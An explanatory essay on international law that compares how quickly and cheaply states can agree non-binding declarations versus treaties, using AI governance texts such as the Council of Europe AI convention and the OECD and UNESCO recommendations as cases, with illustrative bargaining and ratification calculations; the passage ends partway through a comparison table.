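# Negotiation speed and contracting costs in the choice between declarations and treaties

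## The steps a declaration and a treaty must each pass

States that want to cooperate can put their agreement in a treaty or in a non-binding text. A treaty (also called a convention, protocol or agreement) binds the states that join it under international law. A declaration, recommendation, code of conduct or joint political statement does not, and lawyers call such texts non-binding instruments, or soft law. Governments have several reasons to prefer non-binding texts. One argument is that these texts take less effort to draft and negotiate and need no ratification (a state's formal consent to a treaty, usually after approval at home), so governments can have one ready in months. The time, staff, expertise and concessions that go into drafting, approving and later revising an agreement are usually called contracting costs.

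Two texts on artificial intelligence (AI) show the difference in speed between declarations and treaties. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England adopted the Bletchley Declaration on AI in November 2023, within months of Britain announcing the summit. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI on 17 May 2024 after years of work, as CAIDP reported in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). In September 2026 the convention still lacked the five ratifications it needs. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), counted one, from the European Union.

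One pair of texts is not enough to show whether the legal form caused the difference, because the convention is also much longer and more detailed than the declaration, and a different body negotiated it. To see which delays come from the form itself, one has to go through the steps each text must pass.

### What makes a text binding

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title and whether it consists of one document or several related ones. Agreements that include an international organisation fall outside this definition, but Article 3 says this does not affect their legal force. This matters for the AI convention because its only ratification comes from an international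 organisation.

The closest thing to an official definition of a non-binding instrument is recent and provisional. It comes from the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law. Forteau (2025) gave the Commission a first proposal in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, and a drafting committee reworked it in May 2026. As the committee's chair, Fife (2026), explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, the definition covers written agreements whose participants are states, international organisations or both, and which "as such" create no rights or obligations, and have no other binding effects, under international law.

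The committee added "as such" because a non-binding text can still matter legally. It may, for example, help to interpret a treaty or have binding effects within one participant's own legal system. The committee also deliberately called the states in such an agreement "participants" rather than "parties", and avoided the word "conclusion", which the Vienna Convention reserves for the making of treaties.

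Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on what the states intended, which a reader has to infer from the text and its circumstances. Sometimes the intention is explicit. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, cites a 1992 statement on forests whose title begins with the words "Non-Legally Binding", and the capital rules of the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that openly disclaims any intention to give its conclusions legal force. More often the evidence is in the verbs. Treaty drafters write that the parties "shall" do something and add clauses on ratification and entry into force, while drafters of non-binding texts prefer "should" or "will" and leave those clauses out. The verbs are only a clue, since many treaties contain passages that encourage rather than require action. Some scholars also call such passages soft law. Raustiala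 disagrees, arguing that an agreement's demands can be more or less deep, but the agreement is either legally binding or not.

Registration with the United Nations can also help show whether a document is a treaty. Article 102 of the UN Charter obliges member states to register their treaties, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered one before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of political commitments on security and human rights in Europe, specified in the text that it was not eligible for registration. Heads of state and government signed it with great ceremony, so a signature alone does not show that a document is legally binding.

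States sometimes misjudge whether a document is binding. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, which Raustiala treats as a rare hard case, the International Court of Justice held that notes each country had exchanged with Saudi Arabia amounted to a treaty between the two of them. Bahrain's foreign minister protested that he had never meant to make a binding agreement, but the judges relied on the documents. Jurists have still not agreed on a list of tests for telling treaties from non-binding agreements, and in 2025 members of the International Law Commission were debating how best to set out the indicators.

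### The stages of a treaty

A treaty starts with a mandate, a decision by an organisation or a group of states to open negotiations on a subject. For example, the mandate for the Vienna Convention, which itself sets out rules for treaties, came from a UN General Assembly resolution in December 1966 and another a year later.

Next, a committee of experts or a secretariat usually writes a draft, and government delegates then bargain over it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can negotiate by virtue of their office, while others generally need either accreditation or a document known as full powers. In Vienna the delegates met for roughly two months in spring 1968 and roughly six weeks in spring 1969.

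Legal review and translation overlap with the last rounds of bargaining. Lawyers check that the clauses are consistent with one another and with the states' existing obligations, and translators prepare a version in each official language. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all authentic language versions carry equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and they are presumed to mean the same thing. A phrase that is vague in one language and exact in another can therefore cause a dispute later.

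Adoption fixes the final text. By default, every state that took part in drafting must consent. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule (Article 9). Many negotiators instead work by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no participating state objects. A delegation that dislikes the text can stay silent and let it through, which makes consensus a little easier to reach than a unanimous vote in favour. A single objector can still block the text. Conferences and organisations also adopt declarations by consensus, and one state can block those too, even though they are non-binding.

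After adoption, the treaty opens for signature. States may agree that signature alone binds them (Article 12), but the AI convention, like most large treaties, also requires ratification. Until a signatory ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (Article 18). Signing is therefore more than a political gesture, as Portfolio remarks, though it is not a full legal commitment.

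Ratification has a domestic stage and an international stage. The international stage is quick. The state deposits a document with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The domestic stage takes longer and can involve a parliamentary vote, consultation among ministries, a check against existing law and preparing new domestic rules. Even with only two parties, it can last most of a year. The United States and Russia signed a treaty on cutting strategic nuclear weapons on 24 May 2002. According to Raustiala, the US Senate consented on 6 March 2003 and the Russian Duma on 14 May.

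In the last stages, a treaty reaches the required number of ratifications and enters into force, at which point it binds its parties. Negotiators can choose any number. If they choose none, every negotiating state must consent to be bound before the treaty enters into force (Vienna Convention, Article 24), which is why nearly all large treaties specify a number. The Vienna Convention required 35 ratifications and entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after its adoption.

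The AI convention has a far lower threshold for entering into force. According to a summary on LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after the convention opened for signature. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from states that are. Even if all four had arrived on 30 September 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027.

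Even after a treaty enters into force, it binds only the states that have ratified it, so a signatory whose parliament has yet to vote is not bound. A low ratification threshold lets a treaty take effect early, but with few members.

### What a declaration skips

The table takes the stages of a treaty in order and shows what happens to each when the states choose a declaration.

| Stage of a treaty | In a declaration |
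|---|---|
| Mandate | Remains, sometimes only as a host government's announcement |
| Drafting | Remains |
| Bargaining | Remains |
| Legal review and translation | Usually lighter, since no court will apply the text as a treaty |
| Adoption | Remains, and normally ends the process |
| Signature | Optional, and without the duty in Article 18 |
| Ratification | Falls away |
| Threshold of ratifications | Falls away |
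| Entry into force | Falls away |

The treaty steps that a declaration skips entirely all come after adoption, but some official clearance is still needed. Fife notes that certain states have internal rules on how officials adopt non-binding agreements and who may do it, and the committee worded its draft to leave those rules unaffected. A foreign ministry with such rules will still want to see the text before a minister agrees to it.

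Lipson (1991) made the standard case for informality in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, arguing that governments choose informal agreements partly to avoid the political obstacles of ratification and partly to reach agreement "quickly and quietly". Informal agreements avoid ratification by their form, but they are not necessarily quicker to negotiate, because states must still draft and bargain over the text, often under the consensus rule. Whether states haggle less over words that do not bind them is an empirical question.

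Treaties can also avoid the delay that ratification causes. If two states make their treaty binding on signature, they skip every stage that a declaration skips except entry into force, which can then happen on the day of signing. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, negotiating states may also apply a treaty provisionally, in whole or in part, while they wait for ratifications. The slow treaties are those that require ratification and don't provide for provisional application in the meantime. Agreements among many states are commonly of this type, so the contrast with declarations is fair for most purposes, but the delay comes from the clauses on consent and entry into force that negotiators write into the treaty.

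### Two measures of time

A fair comparison of declarations and treaties measures negotiating time and ratification time separately. Negotiating time runs from the formal mandate for a text, or its public announcement, to its adoption. Ratification time, which only treaties have, runs from opening for signature to entry into force. For the Vienna Convention, negotiation took about two and a half years from the first General Assembly resolution, and ratification took ten years and eight months.

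The length of a negotiation depends on the starting date chosen. The International Law Commission worked on the law of treaties from 1949 to 1966, and the Vienna conference negotiated from its draft. Including that work turns the two and a half years into twenty. The AI convention raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a report from a Berlin think tank, gives it a "roughly two-year negotiation period", whereas ISMS.online's *The Framework Convention on AI Is Coming*, a software vendor's article and a weaker source, says it was five years in the making. Both can be right, because the shorter count appears to begin with the formal negotiations and the longer one with the expert work that preceded them.

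Treaties look slower if the count starts at the first expert meeting than if it starts when government delegates first meet, so an author can choose the starting point to suit an argument. The starting point for declarations can be chosen the same way, because a host may circulate drafts privately well before announcing anything, and a political text may borrow language from years of earlier expert reports. A fair comparison uses the same kind of starting point for both forms and, where records of the preparatory work exist, gives both the longer and the shorter count.

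Negotiating time ends at adoption and ratification time begins when the treaty opens for signature, so neither includes any interval between the two. That interval was one day for the Vienna Convention and 111 days for the AI convention, from 17 May to 5 September 2024. For a treaty not yet in force, only a minimum ratification time is known, which for the AI convention was 25 months in early October 2026. An average that leaves such treaties out will make ratification look quicker than it is. Abandoned negotiations likewise make negotiating time look shorter than it is, for both declarations and treaties, because a text that nobody adopted has no end date to record.

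End dates also need checking, because a government's approval of a treaty at home is a different event from the treaty's entry into force, and only entry into force ends the period being measured. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, covers an agreement to found a world organisation for cooperation on AI, signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It gives 26 November 2026 as the date when both the agreement enters into force and the Russian government's decree approving it takes effect.

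## Why non-binding texts should be cheaper and quicker to agree

A declaration spares governments every stage of a treaty that comes after adoption. People who favour quick non-binding texts usually expect governments to spend less time and effort before adoption too, and when they later want to change what they agreed. These further savings are harder to establish because they depend on how officials and ministers behave when a text does not bind them.

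In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson argues that a government that joins a treaty publicly stakes its country's reputation on keeping it. An informal promise is less visible and more equivocal, so other states trust it less, but a government can make or withdraw it more easily. Lipson thought informal agreements could also settle major matters, since the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

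In 1991 Lipson could point to only one general legal study of informal agreements, by Anthony Aust, a British Foreign Office practitioner. Koremenos (2011) still knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas. So for a long time the case for informality rested on reasoning and well-chosen examples.

### Four possible savings

A government might save on drafting, bargaining, domestic approval and later revision by choosing a declaration. These savings have different causes, and some are also possible with a treaty.

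The savings are easiest to picture in drafting, since a non-binding text gets a lighter legal review. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, allow that the bureaucratic costs of making soft law may sometimes be lower than those of making hard law, but they make the point within the explanation of soft law to which they give the least weight.

Part of the time saved in drafting declarations may come from vaguer wording rather than from their lack of legal force. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) use a scale from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal that rates agreements on how precise the rules are, how far they oblige states, and whether a third party can decide disputes. A declaration scores low on obligation but can be as precise as any treaty. The Basel Committee's non-binding capital rules, for example, are technical and detailed. If states tend to write declarations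 in vaguer terms than treaties, a comparison of drafting times will overstate how much time the non-binding form itself saves.

Delegates should fight less over the wording of a text when breaking it would cause smaller losses. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, explains why breaking a treaty causes larger losses. A firm that breaks a contract normally pays damages to the injured firm, but a state that breaks an agreement loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and its partners gain little or nothing from that loss. A treaty makes promises more credible but raises the joint loss if a state breaks them, so states weigh credibility against that loss when they choose a form. Guzman addresses the choice of form, not the length of talks, but if breaking a treaty causes larger losses, a delegation has more reason to contest each verb and hold out for exceptions.

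This saving shrinks when a non-binding text touches on binding rules. States sometimes promote soft law to undermine a treaty they dislike or to influence how others read it. Shaffer and Pollack argue that the soft-law talks then "harden", meaning that delegates share less information, make less effort to persuade one another and bargain more strategically. They think this is most likely where powerful states disagree about who gains, and their example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. A declaration on a subject that no treaty covers should therefore be quicker to negotiate than one on a subject with many existing obligations.

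A declaration more certainly saves effort on domestic approval, since it skips ratification. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), between the United States and the Soviet Union, shows that this saving can occur without the others. Guzman and Meyer recount that President Carter signed it in 1979 but decided not to seek ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not seek ratification either, but that the United States would keep to the terms as long as the Soviet Union did. Both countries did so for several years. They had already done all the bargaining for a treaty, so they avoided only the approval process. The arrangement was also less clear than a treaty in force would have been. Lipson notes that Reagan kept criticising the agreement and left it uncertain which parts the United States would observe.

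Declarations are also easier to revise. Changing a treaty usually means a new text and a new round of ratifications, while states can replace a declaration at their next meeting. Guzman and Meyer add that a state sometimes breaks a rule because it wants the others to follow it to a better one, so the break works as a proposal to amend. A state risks less by doing this under soft law, but it also risks less by ordinary cheating. In their view, soft law is therefore worth choosing only where states expect to gain more from useful departures than they lose from selfish ones.

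Treaty drafters can get part of the saving that non-binding texts offer on revision by including an opt-out amendment procedure (also called tacit acceptance). Under this procedure, a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline, with no new ratification. But negotiators must agree on the procedure in advance, which gives them one more thing to bargain over.

### Why a lasting deal takes longer to settle

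Bargaining over terms can delay a binding agreement even when all sides think it is worth having. Fearon (1998) modelled this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other's cheating later. They called this expectation the shadow of the future. Fearon agreed that a long shadow of the future helps states enforce a deal, but pointed out that they must first agree on the terms.

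In the model, two states negotiate over two possible deals. Both prefer either deal to no deal, but each prefers a different one. For example, France and the United States might be negotiating over trade, with only one question left open, whether France makes a particular concession. Each state can concede at any moment or hold out. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one concedes, and the other then gets its preferred deal. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

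A state that holds out successfully gets better terms for as long as the deal lasts, so it gains far more if the deal lasts thirty years than if it lasts two. Another month without agreement does the same harm in both cases. A longer-lasting deal therefore gives both sides more reason to hold out, and on average they take longer to agree.

Fearon gives a formula for the average delay when the states do not settle at once:

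average delay = (x − y) / ( r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] )

Here x and y are what the first state receives each year under its better and its worse deal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second state receives the rest. c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement. The discount rate r measures how much less the states value a benefit next year than the same benefit now, so a low r means they care a great deal about the future. The delay grows as the two deals move further apart and shrinks as the cost of having no deal rises.

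In Fearon's example, the two deals are as far apart as they can be (x = 1, y = 0), each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and the discount rate r is 10 per cent. The average delay is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the average delay is two years and the chance of settling within a year is about 39 per cent. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side may concede immediately.

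The same reasoning applies to deals that last a fixed time. If the gains from cooperation will disappear after a certain date, states settle sooner on average when that date is nearer. Fearon contrasts central banks, which often agree on joint action to steady a currency, with border disputes such as the one between Japan and Russia over the Kuril Islands, where each side expects any settlement to last for a very long time.

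In the model, negotiation time depends on how long states expect the terms to hold and whether they expect each other to keep them, not on whether the text is a treaty or a declaration. A treaty usually raises both expectations, so the binding form can itself cause delay. But a treaty that expires after five years should be easier to settle than one with no end date, and a declaration that everyone expects to become the standard for decades could take a long time to agree.

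The model also suggests that some declarations are quick because neither side expects the other to keep any deal. Holding out then gains nothing, and there is no point in bargaining seriously. Fearon expects states in that position to do nothing, discuss how they might monitor a future agreement, or sign up to vague commitments for political purposes. A text adopted in a few weeks may therefore reflect a real saving in bargaining or delegates who had little at stake, and the adoption date doesn't show which.

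Fearon's best evidence comes from trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement before the World Trade Organization. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Deadlines that negotiators set themselves were largely useless. In the Uruguay Round, even deadlines set by Congress passed without agreement, because the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments haggled so hard because they expected a GATT agreement to bind them.

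He acknowledges that it is difficult to measure how much governments value the future, and he offers broad comparisons instead of a test. Talks also drag on when the subject is complicated, scientists disagree, or a government needs time to build support at home. The assumption that only two deals are possible is also restrictive. When states can split the difference and know each other's preferences, standard models predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure what the other side would accept, some models predict long delays and others do not. It is safer to treat holding out as one cause of delay among several, and to expect it to matter more for durable deals with unequal terms.

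### Costs that a declaration postpones

Negotiating an agreement is only part of the work of cooperation. Afterwards, states also have to interpret the text, settle disputes about it and extend it to new cases. Binding rules can reduce this later work because the parties have already agreed on what the words mean and who decides when they disagree. A government that compares a declaration with a treaty on the day of adoption sees the extra effort a treaty takes but not the work it may save later.

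Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, describe a similar trade-off for organisations. They argue that states use informal groups, such as the G7 and G20, instead of formal organisations when they need speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weak enforcement, while formal organisations lower the costs of states' dealings with one another. Their example is English football. In the 1860s a group of London clubs wrote down common rules fairly quickly, but by Vabulas and Snidal's account the London and Sheffield associations went on arguing, and a more formal body was needed to end the arguments and adjust the rules as the game grew.

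An informal group can still make a binding agreement on a particular point. But as Vabulas and Snidal observe, its members have to renegotiate the agreement to change it, because they have no standing legal framework for making small changes. Declarations should have the same problem. When the text leaves a question open, the participants have no agreed procedure for answering it, so they must either meet again or each answer it in their own way.

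So a declaration may remove some contracting costs and postpone others. How much it postpones depends largely on how often new questions arise. If states need only one statement of principle, there is little to postpone. If they need to revise the details every year, the declaration becomes the first of a long series of texts. The ministers who adopt it benefit from the early saving, while their successors do most of the later work.

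### Easy subjects and quick texts

Even if declarations take less time to negotiate than treaties on average, that would not show that the non-binding form saves time. States choose the form, and they may choose declarations for matters that were easy to settle anyway.

Guzman and Meyer argue that some problems only need everyone to follow the same rule, and once states have picked one, nobody gains by departing from it. Any way of picking the rule will do, so states may as well use the cheapest. Treaties on these subjects would also have been quick to agree. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, finds that most explanations of informal organisations also assume that states generally pick informal bodies for the problems those bodies handle best. If the explanations are right, the problems that reach informal bodies differ from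 the start from those that reach formal ones.

Average negotiation times could be misleading. In a hypothetical case, ten easy matters take one year each to settle and ten hard ones take four, whatever the legal form. States put eight of the easy matters and two of the hard ones into declarations, and the rest into treaties. The declarations then take 1.6 years on average and the treaties 3.4. An observer would conclude that declarations are about twice as fast, although the legal form had no effect on how long any matter took.

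Average negotiation times can also make declarations look slower to agree than they are. Governments sometimes choose a declaration because a subject is too contentious for a treaty, or because a treaty would affect their sovereignty, and those declarations may take years. Without knowing whether this practice is more common than the one that makes declarations look faster, we can't say in which direction the averages mislead.

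What an agreement covers can greatly affect how quickly it is reached, even when its legal form stays the same. According to Fearon, by July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had bargained for six years over a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and were stuck on how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory and how the inspectors would work. They then began serious work on a narrower ban that needed no such inspections, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside, and they had a treaty that same year. Both treaties would have been binding, so they reached agreement faster because they dropped the dispute over inspections.

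To separate the effect of a text's form from the difficulty of its subject, researchers would ideally compare a declaration and a treaty on the same subject, negotiated by much the same states at about the same time. Such pairs are rare. Fearon suggests a different precaution for studies of cooperation, sampling subjects instead of negotiations. Looking only at negotiations misses the subjects on which governments never started serious talks, perhaps because they saw no hope of enforcing a deal.

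### When is a quick text worth more than a slow one?

Speed has a price if the quicker text achieves less each year. A simple calculation can show when the price is worth paying. Suppose an agreement yields a benefit b each year once it takes effect. It takes effect after a delay d, it costs c to make, and it has a useful life H, meaning the number of years from now until technology or politics overtakes it. Its total value is then

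b × (H − d) − c

The figures below are invented. The declaration yields benefits of 4 a year, takes half a year and costs 1. The treaty yields 10 a year because states take it more seriously, but it takes four years to come into force and costs 3. The last column shows the result if governments adopt the declaration at once and replace it with the treaty after four years.

| Useful life | Declaration | Treaty | Declaration, then treaty |
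|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17 | 7 | 20 |
| 10 years | 37 | 57 | 70 |

The declaration comes out ahead by 10 if the subject will change beyond recognition within five years, and the treaty comes out ahead by 20 if the subject stays much the same for ten. The two are equal if the text stays useful for about 6.7 years.

Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions affect the break-even point most. If the treaty cost only 1 to make, the same as the declaration, the break-even point would fall only from 6.7 years to 6.3. If the treaty took two years instead of four, it would fall to 3.3 years. In this example the time lost matters much more than the effort spent, although both are contracting costs. The yearly benefit matters even more, since a treaty worth 6 a year instead of 10 would need a useful life of 12 years to match the declaration. Anyone who argues for a treaty therefore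 has to show that binding states makes them behave differently.

The formula also treats the delay as fixed, but Fearon's argument suggests that part of it is not. Delegates should hold out for less time when they expect an agreement to matter for five years rather than ten. If the whole four-year delay came from haggling and shrank in proportion to the useful life, a treaty with a five-year life would take two years. Its value would be 27, compared with 17 for the declaration. Delays that do not shrink, such as waiting for parliaments, cause most of the loss in a treaty's value on fast-moving subjects.

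The last column of the table assumes that the declaration does not slow down the treaty. A declaration can help states settle the main points first, as firms sometimes do with a non-binding letter of intent before they write a contract, but it can also give governments an excuse to put the treaty off. With the figures above, adopting the declaration first adds 13 to the value of the treaty alone, but each year of delay to the treaty takes away 6, so a delay of a little over two years would use up the gain. The declaration's value of 37 is also too high if states have to keep renegotiating it. If they incurred the cost of 1 again every two years, the declaration would be worth 33 over ten years.

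### The wait for ratifications

How long ratification takes depends partly on arithmetic that negotiators control. Suppose n states sign on the opening day, and each of them ratifies at a constant yearly rate h. With h = 0.1, a state that has not yet ratified has roughly a 10 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. The treaty enters into force on the k-th ratification. The expected wait is

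1/(nh) + 1/((n − 1)h) + … + 1/((n − k + 1)h)

Each term is the expected gap between one ratification and the next. With 20 signatories, ratifications arrive at first at a rate of two a year, so the first takes half a year on average. Each later gap is slightly longer because fewer states remain to ratify. For a threshold of five ratifications, the gaps are about 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.63 years, so the average wait is roughly 2.8 years. On the same assumptions, the wait is longer than five years about 6 per cent of the time.

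Raising the threshold from five ratifications to ten increases the expected wait to 6.7 years. If all 20 states had to ratify, as the Vienna Convention requires by default, the wait would be about 36 years, because the gaps between the last few ratifications are so long.

The formula assumes that governments decide independently, are equally likely to ratify, and have the same chance of ratifying each year. In practice, all three assumptions fail. Governments watch one another, so ratification by a large state or a neighbour may encourage others to ratify, while a large state that holds back may discourage them. The chance of ratification is also close to zero in the first months, while ministries prepare for approval at home. If that work takes every government a year, the expected wait rises from 2.8 years to 3.8.

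Some governments sign to take part in the ceremony and never ratify. If five of the 20 signatories never ratify, the expected wait for five ratifications is 3.9 years, even with no preparation time. States that did not sign can often join later, which shortens the wait. A rule that some ratifications must come from a particular group of states lengthens it.

The two calculations together imply that ratification takes up 2.8 years of the invented treaty's four-year delay, leaving 1.2 for everything before it. If the signatories applied the treaty provisionally from signature, the delay would fall to 1.2 years and the treaty would overtake the declaration at a useful life of only two years. But every signatory would have to agree to this, and a government can't if its parliament insists on voting first.

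## The OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, a year after it decided to prepare them. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two years after its member states asked for one. Both texts are non-binding and needed no ratification, so legal form can't explain why UNESCO's took twice as long. They also cover much of the same ground, and both came from standing organisations with their own staff.

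### Twelve months at the OECD

According to the official chronology of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form a group of experts to work out principles on AI, aiming for a draft recommendation in 2019. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's final paper into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted the recommendation on 22 May.

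Governments took part in the drafting from the start. National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated the experts, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a note from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body. An OECD list of participants shows that Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the committee that had to approve the draft. Officials from several governments had already worked on the draft before it reached the committee, which probably helps to explain why approval took only about a month.

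Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* requires the mutual agreement of all members for a recommendation. A member that abstains does not block the text, which then applies only to the others. The OECD had 36 members in May 2019, and each had to agree or abstain. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania also signed up, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported, but the Council could have adopted the recommendation without them.

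The OECD's committee already had the delegates, procedures and staff that a new forum would have needed to assemble first. Its history under earlier names goes back to 1982, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The OECD had also held a forum on AI in 2016 and an international conference in 2017. It already had standards on privacy, digital security and responsible business conduct, so the new text could keep to matters specific to AI. The experts had agreed on what an AI system is, and on the stages of its life cycle, before the committee wrote its draft. The principles took about three years, counting from the 2016 forum.

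### Two years at UNESCO

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, asked for a draft recommendation by its next session, in November 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes the steps in between. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all world regions, who wrote a first version in six weeks. A public consultation followed from June to August. It included a deliberation with 611 participants from more than 54 countries, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Governments received the draft in September and had until the end of the year to comment. Forty-eight member states did, and the secretariat worked their comments into the text in January and February 2021.

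Delegates began negotiating the UNESCO recommendation on 26 April 2021, seventeen months after the mandate, with 102 member states taking part online. In five days they covered the first 25 of 141 paragraphs and left five of them unresolved. At that pace, the remaining paragraphs would have needed more than four further weeks of meetings, but the schedule had room for only one.

The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, filled the gap with informal consultations, which took more than 40 hours on twelve days over three weeks. Seventy countries sent 130 experts, who had over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs to consider. That left about eight minutes per amendment on average, though some paragraphs took hours. Delegations had agreed to discuss only substantive amendments that were important to them and did not reopen settled points. Many withdrew proposals that found no support. The formal session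 of 21 to 25 June then approved most paragraphs one by one as the consultations had left them.

Many of the arguments were about rights and values. Delegates agreed to stop calling access to information a right but to keep the word for privacy, and Britain and Singapore would have preferred the wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity", and Iran wanted a passage on unilateral coercive measures (sanctions). Shaffer and Pollack's argument that talks on soft law harden when the text touches binding rules fits some of these disputes, since states were arguing over how the recommendation would relate to human rights law. Global Partners Digital (2021), a civil society group working on digital rights, also complained between the two sessions that the draft left the relationship between ethics and human rights unclear.

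The lack of legal force did help end some arguments. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data, most delegations refused, because the text was non-binding and every country's own law would stand anyway. States that lost a point could also have their concern recorded in the rapporteur's report, a milder step than blocking the text. But delegates still argued over wording that could not bind them. Russia insisted on adding that states would apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and the meeting accepted this, although several delegations thought it was obvious.

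After the text was settled in June, adoption had to wait five months for the General Conference. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* dates the adoption to 23 November 2021, as does Republic World (2021), citing the news agency Xinhua. Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a policy tracker, gives 24 November.

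Two features of UNESCO made a faster result unlikely whatever the delegates did. The General Conference normally meets every two years, so a text that it commissions at one session has to wait for the next. UNESCO also uses the same procedural rules for recommendations and conventions, and its *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) cites these rules as the basis for sending the draft to governments. A UNESCO recommendation therefore seems to go through much the same preparation as a UNESCO treaty and to save time mainly after adoption.

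### The OECD revisions of 2023 and 2024

Guzman and Meyer expect non-binding texts to be easier to revise than treaties, and the OECD has revised its principles twice. The first revision, in 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. The committee approved the new wording on 16 October, and the Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. The earlier work on the wording took longer, but the OECD's chronology gives no starting date for it.

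The new definition covers systems whose objectives are not stated explicitly and systems that keep changing after release. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs an AI system can produce, to make clear that the principles cover generative AI, meaning systems that write text or make images. In December the committee approved a separate memorandum explaining the definition, a small example of interpretive work after adoption.

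The second revision covered the principles themselves. In 2019 the Council had asked for a report on the recommendation within five years. Officials sent delegates a questionnaire in December 2023, the report went to the Council in April 2024, and ministers adopted the changes on 3 May, so the visible part of the work took about five months. All 38 members had to agree or abstain. Under the new text, it should be possible to override, repair or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm, and companies should behave responsibly throughout a system's life. The text also deals with misuse and with false information that AI amplifies, and it mentions environmental sustainability.

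The OECD (2024) announced the second revision as a response to general-purpose and generative AI. That fairly describes the motive, but the recommendation's provisions use neither term and do not single out the most capable models for special treatment. In its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) had concluded that the 2019 text was still fit for purpose overall. The principles are so broad that a new kind of AI rarely conflicts with them, which makes them easy to keep up to date but limits how much guidance they give on any particular system.

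The revisions look slower when counted from the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass audience, at the end of November 2022. The OECD changed its definition about eleven months later and its principles about seventeen months later, which was longer than it had taken to produce the original text. Most of the second delay came before the questionnaire went out, and the five-year reporting deadline determined the date of the revision. A non-binding form makes a revision quick once someone starts it, but does not ensure that anyone will. As of September 2026, the OECD's legal database showed no further revision, and the next report to the Council is due by May 2029.

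According to the report to the Council, the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted the OECD's revised definition. Two binding texts therefore now use a definition that came from a non-binding one.

UNESCO left some material out of its recommendation to keep it from becoming outdated. The text avoids a single definition of AI because, as Republic World reported, the definition would have to change with the technology. Delegates also cut long lists from the draft, partly because lists go out of date. These omissions make later revision easier, but without a shared definition, each government decides what counts as AI.

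### Parties, scope and the calendar

Dividing each process into three stages shows where the extra year went. The durations are to the nearest month.

| Stage | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| From the mandate to the experts' draft | 9 months (May 2018 to February 2019) | 10 months (November 2019 to September 2020) |
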